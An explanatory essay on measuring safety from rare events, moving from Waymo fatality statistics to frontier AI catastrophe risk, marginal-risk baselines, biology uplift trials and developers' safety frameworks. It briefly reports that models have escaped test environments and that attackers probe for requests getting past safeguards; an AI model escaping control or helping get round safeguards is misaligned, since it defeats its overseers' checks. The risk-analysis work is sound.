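If a regulator does settle on a target, the simplest way to show it is met would be to drive a long way without killing anyone, and a short calculation gives the distance needed.

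If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number of deaths over n miles follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare random events. The expected number is λn, and the probability of having none at all is e<sup>-λn</sup>. A fleet with a high λ would be unlikely to have a clean record, so a clean record counts against high values of λ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

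e<sup>-λn</sup> = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an event rate at about 3/n after n miles with no events. It works for any unit of exposure, so after 300 flights without an accident, the upper bound is about one accident per 100 flights.

Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the human one. Their formula treats each mile as a separate trial, but for events this rare it gives the same answer as dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup> deaths per mile, which is 275 million miles at 95% confidence. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which they say the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance falls to about 64 million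 miles, and at 99% it rises to about 420 million.

The rule requires 30 million hours without a death for the European figure of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. The EU has so far generally limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, though it is now lifting that limit for valet parking. If each vehicle in one year's quota ran 12 hours a day, together they would take about four and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

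Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing a fleet's injury rate takes far less driving. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives 3.9 million injury-free miles. But even a fleet with half the human injury rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without an injury. Kalra and Paddock describe the failure-free distances as a theoretical lower limit.

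### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

A self-driving fleet that kills people 20% less often than human drivers would prevent thousands of deaths a year if it replaced all American driving, but its advantage would be very hard to detect in the data.

Call the human death rate H. Over n miles, human drivers would be expected to kill Hn people and the fleet 0.8Hn, a difference of 0.2Hn. The fleet's actual count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(0.8Hn). For the result to be significant at the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

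0.2Hn = 1.645 × √(0.8Hn), so Hn ≈ 54.

The fleet therefore has to drive far enough that human drivers would kill 54 people over the same distance, compared with three under the rule of three. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 5 billion miles. The fleet itself would have about 43 deaths over that distance.

Smaller improvements are harder to demonstrate, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. Demonstrating a 10% improvement would take about 22 billion miles. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles, and would need about 11 billion for a four-in-five chance.

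Kalra and Paddock also considered how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. It would need to record 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet. They point out that a safer vehicle takes longer to measure because it has fewer deaths per mile.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, gives the same 5 billion miles as RAND for a 20% improvement but criticises the method behind it. RAND and two car-industry models all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The paper proposes an upper confidence limit for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The criticism barely affects the 5 billion miles, because the normal approximation is adequate with 43 deaths. It doesn't affect the 275 million, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it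 without the approximation. But it matters for a large improvement. For a fleet with half the human death rate, the normal formula gives about 500 million miles, while an exact Poisson calculation gives about 840 million for a 50% chance of passing.

### What today's mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, nearly the 275 million in their best-known example. It covered about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles would take 16 months instead of 12.5 years. But Waymo drove them while running a service on public roads, so the total doesn't refute the conclusion about testing before release. At the same pace, the 5 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would still take about 25 years.

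The rule of three applies only when no events have occurred. Waymo's combined category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. For k events, the Poisson upper bound is the expected number at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Dividing that number by the miles driven gives the upper bound on the rate. The human benchmark here is the IIHS figure of about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

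| Fatal crashes | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Upper bound per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 216 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 352 million |

With zero or one fatal crash, Waymo's rate would be statistically significantly below the human benchmark. With two, the difference would fall just short of significance, and about four more weeks of driving without another fatal crash would make it significant. With three, the best estimate would still be half the human rate, but the data could not rule out a rate somewhat above the human one. Both Waymo's count and the human benchmark include crashes in which somebody else was entirely to blame.

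It would be even harder to show that the European figure is met. At an average of 30 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound would be 3.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour, more than three times the figure in the footnote. At 15 mph the same miles would take twice as many hours, and the bound would still be above that figure.

All these calculations treat the human rate as known exactly. Kalra and Paddock assumed this to get the most favourable case. Because benchmarks can be as sensitive to method as the ones for San Francisco, a regulator should probably want a margin well beyond statistical significance.

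### New software and new cities

The calculations also assume that the rate λ is constant, which it isn't for a fleet that changes its software every few weeks and keeps expanding to new cities.

A regulator that accepted only the miles driven by the current release would exclude most of the evidence. Suppose that release had driven 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate, however good the record of earlier releases was. Dividing the miles by city also raises the bound. If four cities had equal mileage and no deaths, the bound for each would be four times that for the whole fleet. Pooling all the miles avoids this, but it assumes that driving in Phoenix two years ago is evidence about driving today in a city the cars have just entered.

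*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, calls the assumption "invariance of everything". It still describes the calculation as useful, because a claim that fails even under such ideal conditions is clearly overoptimistic. Its author and colleagues also reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to calculate how much driving adds to the confidence people already had in the vehicle's safety. They consider this more realistic, since nobody would put a vehicle on the road without taking many precautions first.

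Prior evidence can make a shorter test useful. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a new release has a fifth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, little more than a third of the 275 million miles, the probability that it has twice the human rate falls from 10% to about 1.5%. Somebody who started at even odds would still put that probability at about 12%. They and the engineers would then disagree about the basis for the initial 90%, which the test miles can't settle.

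Regulators can at least collect the information needed to separate driving under old software from driving under new software. EU rules require the record of each event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, to include the software version in use, and Ciuffo and colleagues expect manufacturers' yearly reports to include cumulative distance and operating time. In the United States, Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA to require mileage data too.

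Fatal crashes are nevertheless too rare to reveal a bad release quickly. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would drive about 34 million miles in two months. If a release made its cars as likely to be in a fatal crash as human-driven ones, there would still be almost an even chance of no fatal crashes in that time. Injury crashes would give a much earlier warning. There would be about 126 in those two months at the human benchmark, compared with about 23 at Waymo's usual rate. A regulator who relies on that warning has to assume that injuries and deaths rise and fall together, and Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to test this.

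## Why frontier AI catastrophe has no measured rate

Waymo's fatal crash rate is uncertain because its cars have been in so few fatal crashes. Frontier AI has caused no catastrophes, and there is no agreed denominator for calculating a rate. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, contrasts frontier AI with aviation, where regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail.

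Measuring a crash rate requires a count of crashes, a unit of exposure such as miles driven, and a fleet that stays much the same while the miles accumulate. Judging whether that rate is better or worse than what came before also requires an incumbent, which for self-driving cars is the human driver. All of these requirements are problems for frontier AI.

### No events to count

A count of zero is informative only if someone would have noticed an event. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this for automated vehicles in California, where companies testing them must report every collision within ten days. They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. The database had no automated-vehicle incidents in 54% of the months they compared, although the state had at least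 one collision on file for every month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. They label harms with an empty record "No Evidenced Occurrence", which leaves open whether any occurred.

An incident that killed 50 people would be noticed, but investigators might not discover that an AI model had played a part in it. An attacker who used a model to plan the release of a pathogen has no reason to say so, and governments sometimes keep the details of terrorism cases secret. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report catastrophic harms, and New York's law does the same from 2027, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that neither law requires the reports to be public. The correct count of such incidents so far is probably zero, but later counts could be too low.

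### No agreed unit of exposure

Suppose a model has answered a billion queries and no catastrophe has followed. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the event-free exposure, gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion queries. If the model answers a billion queries a day, that bound would allow three catastrophes a day, even though it looks close to aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

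Queries also differ far more than miles do. Almost all of them are harmless, and the few that matter come from people who disguise what they want. Counting deployments from the developer's figures instead would miss stolen copies of a model and models that escaped during testing. Counting model-years requires deciding whether an updated version is a new model. Developer-years are easy to count, but they give a small company with one model the same weight as a company with a billion users.

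None of these units is wrong. A query is a reasonable unit for harmful advice, and a developer-year might suit the theft of a model. But each unit implies a different forecast. If risk is proportional to the number of queries, it doubles when use doubles, whereas if it is proportional to the number of developers, it stays the same until another company enters the market.

Researchers sometimes have to use very indirect measures. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight software projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They caution that the result describes how reporting changes with the tools' availability, not the risk per use.

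### AI harms that do have a denominator

Some AI harms have better data, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a procedure for identifying them. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and the period covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, from direct measurements if possible, otherwise from a combination of partial sources, and failing that from expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

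The result is a trend, not an absolute level of risk. "Mitigating" means exposure is growing while harm per unit of exposure falls, and "escalating" means harm per unit is rising while exposure holds steady or grows. The worked examples soon run out of data.

| Harm | Evidence of harm | Evidence of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle incidents with injury or damage | 537 in 2024, 1,021 in 2025 | About 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating |
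| Chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it | About 2.4 million conversations in 2024, 4 million in 2025 | About 4 million relevant conversations, then 12 million | Mitigating |
| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors | Documented cases only | Estimated share of places whose police use it | Unclassifiable |
| Investment scams using deepfakes | Fraud complaints, few of which mention AI | Number of attempts unknown | Unclassifiable |
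| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms | A changing sample of breaches | Number of attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |

Even the mileage for automated vehicles is an estimate. The analysts combined an industry association's totals with two milestones Waymo had announced and a guess at Waymo's share of all driverless miles. They allowed for an error of up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The fall from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles was large enough to remain despite this uncertainty, and their model gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

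The chatbot estimate is weaker, with a weight of 59%. It relies on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The analysts assumed that the same share applied to other companies' chatbots, and that those chatbots handled such conversations equally well. On these assumptions, the share of these conversations that chatbots handled badly fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimate is possible because the harm is common and OpenAI published a figure that its competitors had not.

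### New models and adapting attackers

Waymo also updates its software often, but each release does the same job on the same kinds of road. A new frontier model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. If last year's models could not have guided a novice through making a pathogen, their clean record is not evidence that a model with that ability is safe.

Tests go out of date for the same reason. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) consider two kinds especially thorough: expert attempts to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But the results apply only to the model tested and soon become obsolete. Incident reports, in their view, are too scarce for robust statistics and may not indicate how new models will behave.

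Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% and the company's Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Data on released models can therefore lag behind the models a developer already has.

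Attackers make the rate even less stable. Other road users don't usually try to make a robotaxi crash, but attackers search for requests that get past a model's safeguards. If one developer blocks them, they can switch to another company's model, and if a method works, others can copy it. The rate of misuse therefore depends on what attackers know and which other tools they have, as well as on the model.

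Developers can count only the attackers they catch. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites Anthropic's data on 793 people or groups that the company confirmed had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group had sought help with about 15 distinct hacking techniques. Nobody knows how many others escaped notice, and those may well have been more skilled.

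### Cyberattack, biological attack and loss of control

Of the three main scenarios, cyberattacks have by far the most historical data. The telecoms company Verizon analysed 22,052 security incidents for the year to October 2024, of which 12,195 were confirmed data breaches. For the following year it analysed more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches.

The monitoring framework still could not establish whether AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms were becoming more common relative to attacks. Verizon's count for large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The framework attributes the fall mostly to chance and to changes in who contributes data. Large firms also tend to deal with failed attacks internally, and attackers don't report them, so nearly all of these firms' incidents in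 Verizon's data are breaches and nobody knows how many attacks failed. Verizon doesn't record which financial breaches involved AI either. The framework assumes that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector do, which leaves no group of attacks without AI for comparison.

Ordinary breaches are also a poor guide to catastrophic ones. To estimate the frequency of attacks that shut down a power grid from thousands of database thefts, an analyst has to assume how quickly attacks become rarer as they become more severe. Estimating Waymo's fatal crash rate from its injury crashes raises a similar problem, but human drivers have had enough of both kinds of crash to show the usual ratio.

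The record of biological attacks is sparse. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because twenty years without an attack would rule out only annual probabilities above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The bound would also cover all biological attacks, with or without AI, and most of those years would predate any model that could help with an attack.

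The method that Murray and colleagues propose first estimates the risk without AI, then how much AI adds. They note that the method works differently for loss of control, because there is no "baseline". A robotaxi replaces a human driver who might have crashed on the same trip, whereas a model that escapes its developer's control doesn't replace an earlier system that escaped at a known rate. Models have escaped from test environments, but those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe.

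### What a clean record is worth

The years without a catastrophe are evidence that frontier AI is safe, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. If eight developers have each worked on frontier models for five years, they have accumulated 40 developer-years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on each developer's annual probability of a catastrophe is 3/40, or 7.5% (7.2% by an exact calculation).

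Supporting an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per developer-year would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 3,750 years for the same eight companies. The 7% bound applies to a single developer, and the corresponding bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe among all eight in a year is about 45%.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, gives a best estimate instead of an upper bound. It assumes that, before any data, every annual probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s events in n years, the estimated probability of an event in the next year is

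(s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no events in 40 developer-years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/42, or about 2.4%, per developer per year. But with no data the rule gives 1/2, so it starts by assuming that a catastrophe in the first year is as likely as not. Statisticians often use another starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 and produces an estimate of 1/82. More years without a catastrophe would reduce both estimates, but the first would stay about twice the second, so the choice of starting assumption would still matter.

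Both rules assume that the years are independent and the underlying probability is constant, and neither assumption fits frontier AI. If only the latest year involved models similar to today's, the relevant record is eight developer-years. The upper bound for each developer then rises from 7% to 31%, and Laplace's estimate rises from 1/42 to 1/10.

The developers' records aren't independent either. They use similar training methods and face many of the same attackers, so a flaw in one company's safeguards may also exist at the others. If the developers' outcomes were completely dependent, 40 developer-years would provide no more evidence than five calendar years, and the upper bound for each developer would be 45%. The records are probably partly dependent, but a record with no events can't show how much.

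Growth weakens the evidence further. Suppose risk is proportional to use, and use has doubled annually, from 1 unit to 16 over five years. The total so far is 31 units, and next year alone will add 32. By the rule of three, the probability of at least one catastrophe next year could then be as high as about 95%. The bound is this high because the past five years together contain less exposure than the coming year and so rule out very little about it, not because a catastrophe is likely.

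Five years without a catastrophe count against some very high estimates of the risk. If the whole industry had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through five years without one would be only 3%. That chance rises to 59% if the annual risk is 10%, 95% if it is 1%, and 99.95% if it is 0.01%. Someone who thought the annual risk was 1% and someone who thought it was 0.01% would both have expected no catastrophe, so neither has much reason to change their mind. A regulator choosing a tolerable level of risk would need to distinguish between those two levels.

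### Choosing a reference class

Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by placing it in a reference class, a broader group that includes events that have happened, and using the frequency within that group. But any event belongs to many groups. An analyst could class advanced AI with new technologies in general, very few of which have threatened humanity's survival, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the existing ones. The data don't show which comparison is better.

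*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) calculated a starting probability that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can) will cause human extinction by 2070. It ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference classes and how they were combined. The highest estimate is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, whereas the two human injury rates for San Francisco differed by a factor of five.

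Extinction is the hardest case to measure because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, it would require events that have historically been very improbable or have never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on such risks makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that concrete evidence might arrive too late to act on, but governments still have to decide which threats deserve attention.

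Defenders of such forecasts reply that numbers make vague disagreements explicit and let people reason about events that have no clear reference class. That is a fair reason to state a probability, and Freitas Groff's range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison, but the range is not a measured rate. Even Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds in principle, describe current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable.

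### Whether survival distorts the record

A further argument applies only to catastrophes that would leave nobody to count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate how likely such events are, because anybody who looks back will find a history in which humanity survived, however common the events are. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human existence, not to the AI company.)

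Their best-known example supposes a 50% chance of a disaster in each period and a 10% chance that humanity survives each one. In any period that humanity survives, the probability that a disaster occurred is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

Survivors would therefore expect to find disasters in about one period out of 11, although the true chance was one in two. The observed frequency would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

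Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that survivors should not multiply the rate they observe by 5.5, because long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare. If the chance of a disaster in each period were one in two, humanity would have about one chance in 10<sup>26</sup> of surviving 100 periods. If it were one in 11, the chance would be about one in 5,000. Survival is therefore far more likely under the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this exactly cancels the correction. Survivors who observe disasters in one period out of 11 over a long history should conclude that the true rate is about one in 11. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion, though its author reports being extremely uncertain.

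One reader defends a weaker version of the argument in a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. The reader argues that people in a much more dangerous world would find much the same history behind them, so past survival should not be strong evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. Thomas's reply to the original argument applies here too, since far fewer people in the dangerous world would be alive to look back. But the commenter has a point about new kinds of catastrophe, because humanity's long survival is evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which were a danger throughout, but only weak evidence about a technology that did not exist during that time.

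The dispute makes no practical difference for most frontier AI catastrophes, because an attack that killed 50 people, or even millions, would leave plenty of survivors to record it. For extinction, Thomas compares a record with no fatal events to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, which would justify confidence that heads is very unlikely. But frontier AI has existed for only a few years, and its models have become more capable each year, so its clean record would be weak evidence about extinction even if Thomas is right.

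## Using the world without the model as the baseline

Nobody has measured a catastrophe rate for frontier AI, but an analyst can still ask how much more likely a catastrophe is with a particular model than without it. The difference is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. This comparison is the closest counterpart to the one with human drivers, because both measure a new technology against what people would have had otherwise.

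*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) writes the comparison as a subtraction:

uplift = risk with the AI assistant − risk with no AI assistant

Each risk is the expected harm per year, which depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed given the time the attacker puts in, and how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose ten novices a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 1.5% chance with it. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.10 to 0.15 a year, so the marginal risk is 0.05 attacks a year. The calculation treats safeguards as delay, since an attacker who has to work around refusals needs longer to get the same help.

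The parallel with driving is imperfect. A robotaxi trip can replace one that a person would have driven, so a safe fleet lowers the total number of crashes. But attackers who gain access to a model add it to the books, tools and contacts they already had. Unless the model helps defenders even more, its marginal risk of misuse will be above zero, and a rule of "no worse than today" would forbid it. A regulator who wants to permit such models has to choose a tolerable increase in risk, which the baseline doesn't supply.

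The comparison is closer to driving when an AI system takes over an existing task. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes comparing such a system with the process it would replace, even if nobody can establish the right answers for either one. It notes that people often regard long-standing processes as safe merely by convention. But a general-purpose model does not replace any single process.

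Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal limits for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If a model raises the probability of an attack by 50%, it adds 0.005 percentage points to an annual probability of 0.01%, but 0.5 points to a probability of 1%. An experiment might measure the 50% increase, but converting it into an absolute increase requires the missing rate, which is the probability of an attack without the model.

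### Which world to compare with

"Without the model" could mean a world with no AI, a world with older AI, or today's world with only that model removed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several baselines that developers could use.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
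|---|---|---|
| No AI | What the model adds to books, search engines and human help | Attackers increasingly use AI, so this world is harder to observe |
| AI as of a fixed date, such as 2023 | What AI has added since then | Other models may already give the same help |
| The developer's last model | What the new release adds | Small increases accumulate |
| Competitors' current models | What attackers can do only with the new model | The least careful competitor can set the level |

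The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a model. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with a search engine, 3% with the best AI of 2023, 5% with the developer's last model, 6% with a competitor's model and 6.5% with the new model. The new model adds 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 or 0.5 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied.

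The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) draws a similar distinction between "static" standards, set at one date and never adjusted, and "marginal" assessments, which measure what a model adds to everything now available. The labels are a little confusing, since a comparison with 2023 also measures an increase, but only the marginal baseline changes over time.

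A fixed date gives everyone a clear and consistent standard. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper, for example, simply comparing today's risk with that of 2023 would wrongly attribute the equipment's effect to AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this second problem in its definition of one biological and chemical weapons threshold, which refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, meaning today's world with old models. Nobody can observe that world directly, but researchers could imitate it by giving a control group only those models.

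In mid-2025 the other large developers mostly used moving baselines. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would qualify under a literal reading.

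Researchers who model cyberattacks tend to start from a world without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates each risk twice, first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI and then assuming that every attacker uses it fully. The difference between the two estimates is the contribution of AI as a whole, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether one more release is acceptable.

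### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

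Participants had five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols or equipment training, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

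The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

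That range includes both a modest reduction in success and a more than twofold increase. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The comparison rested on nine completions, compared with 64 crashes in the insurance institute's study of Waymo.

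The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better in cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes.

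In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models keep improving and people are getting better at using them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

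Computer-based trials are cheaper to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. This design tests knowledge and planning but not manual skill. In the laboratory trial, models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices only modest help, so a large effect on a computer-based test would not establish an equally large effect in laboratory work.

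Uplift trials count successes among people with and without the technology, data that frontier AI otherwise lacks. Their unit of exposure is one person attempting one set of tasks. They can't show how many people would seriously attempt an attack, how many would try because of the model, or whether a novice who succeeded at the tasks could go on to kill anyone.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophic attack starts at 1.0%. A regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the current level, and each new model adds 0.2.

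| Release | Annual probability afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

Every release passes, even though together they double the risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If the regulator had kept the original 1.0% as the baseline, the second release would have failed, because it takes the total increase to 0.4 points. A relative limit would allow an even larger increase. If each release raised the risk by 20% and the limit were 25%, five releases would all pass and take the probability to about 2.5%.

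The example also works only if the regulator can tell 0.2 points from 0.25. If the probability of an attack is proportional to success on a typical task, the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 means that the model's effect on a starting probability of 1.0% could be anything from a reduction of 0.26 points to an increase of 1.62 points. The same data would therefore be consistent with a model that easily meets the limit and with one whose effect is about six times the limit.

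A larger trial would narrow the range, but detecting a small effect takes many participants, just as detecting a small improvement in road deaths takes billions of miles of driving. If 6.6% of novices complete the core tasks without AI and a model raises that by a fifth, to 7.9%, a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator could instead allow for the uncertainty by setting a stricter limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends adequate safety margins for this reason, along with comparisons against an appropriate base case. But with a range this wide, a cautious margin might rule out nearly every model.

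A good argument for marginal risk is that it isolates what a developer causes. A company can change what its own model adds but has little control over what an attacker learned at university. Suppose a regulator capped the annual probability of an attack at 0.5% when it was already 1.0% without AI. A rule based only on total risk would then forbid every model, including one that added no risk.

The usual reply is that someone must also cap the total risk. In the table, a cap of 1.5% would have allowed two releases and stopped the third. Alaga and Chen warn that post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers specify their baseline, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

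The two limits are reasonably compatible, but a cap on the total requires an estimate of the total. An uplift trial can't provide one, and neither can a developer that knows only its own products. A regulator would also have to decide who may use the last 0.1 points below the cap. Allocating them first come, first served would reward whoever released a dangerous model soonest.

### Competitors as the reference point

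Several companies let their competitors' behaviour affect their own safeguards. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm.

A sentence in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of certain protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025. But the September version, as Williams and colleagues quote it, still presents some safeguards as effective only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available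 models with weaker security. This allowance is most persuasive for theft, since guarding a model against thieves achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

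An outsider can't easily confirm such things about a competitor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. If a company can be that unsure about its own model, its judgement of a competitor's model deserves less confidence.

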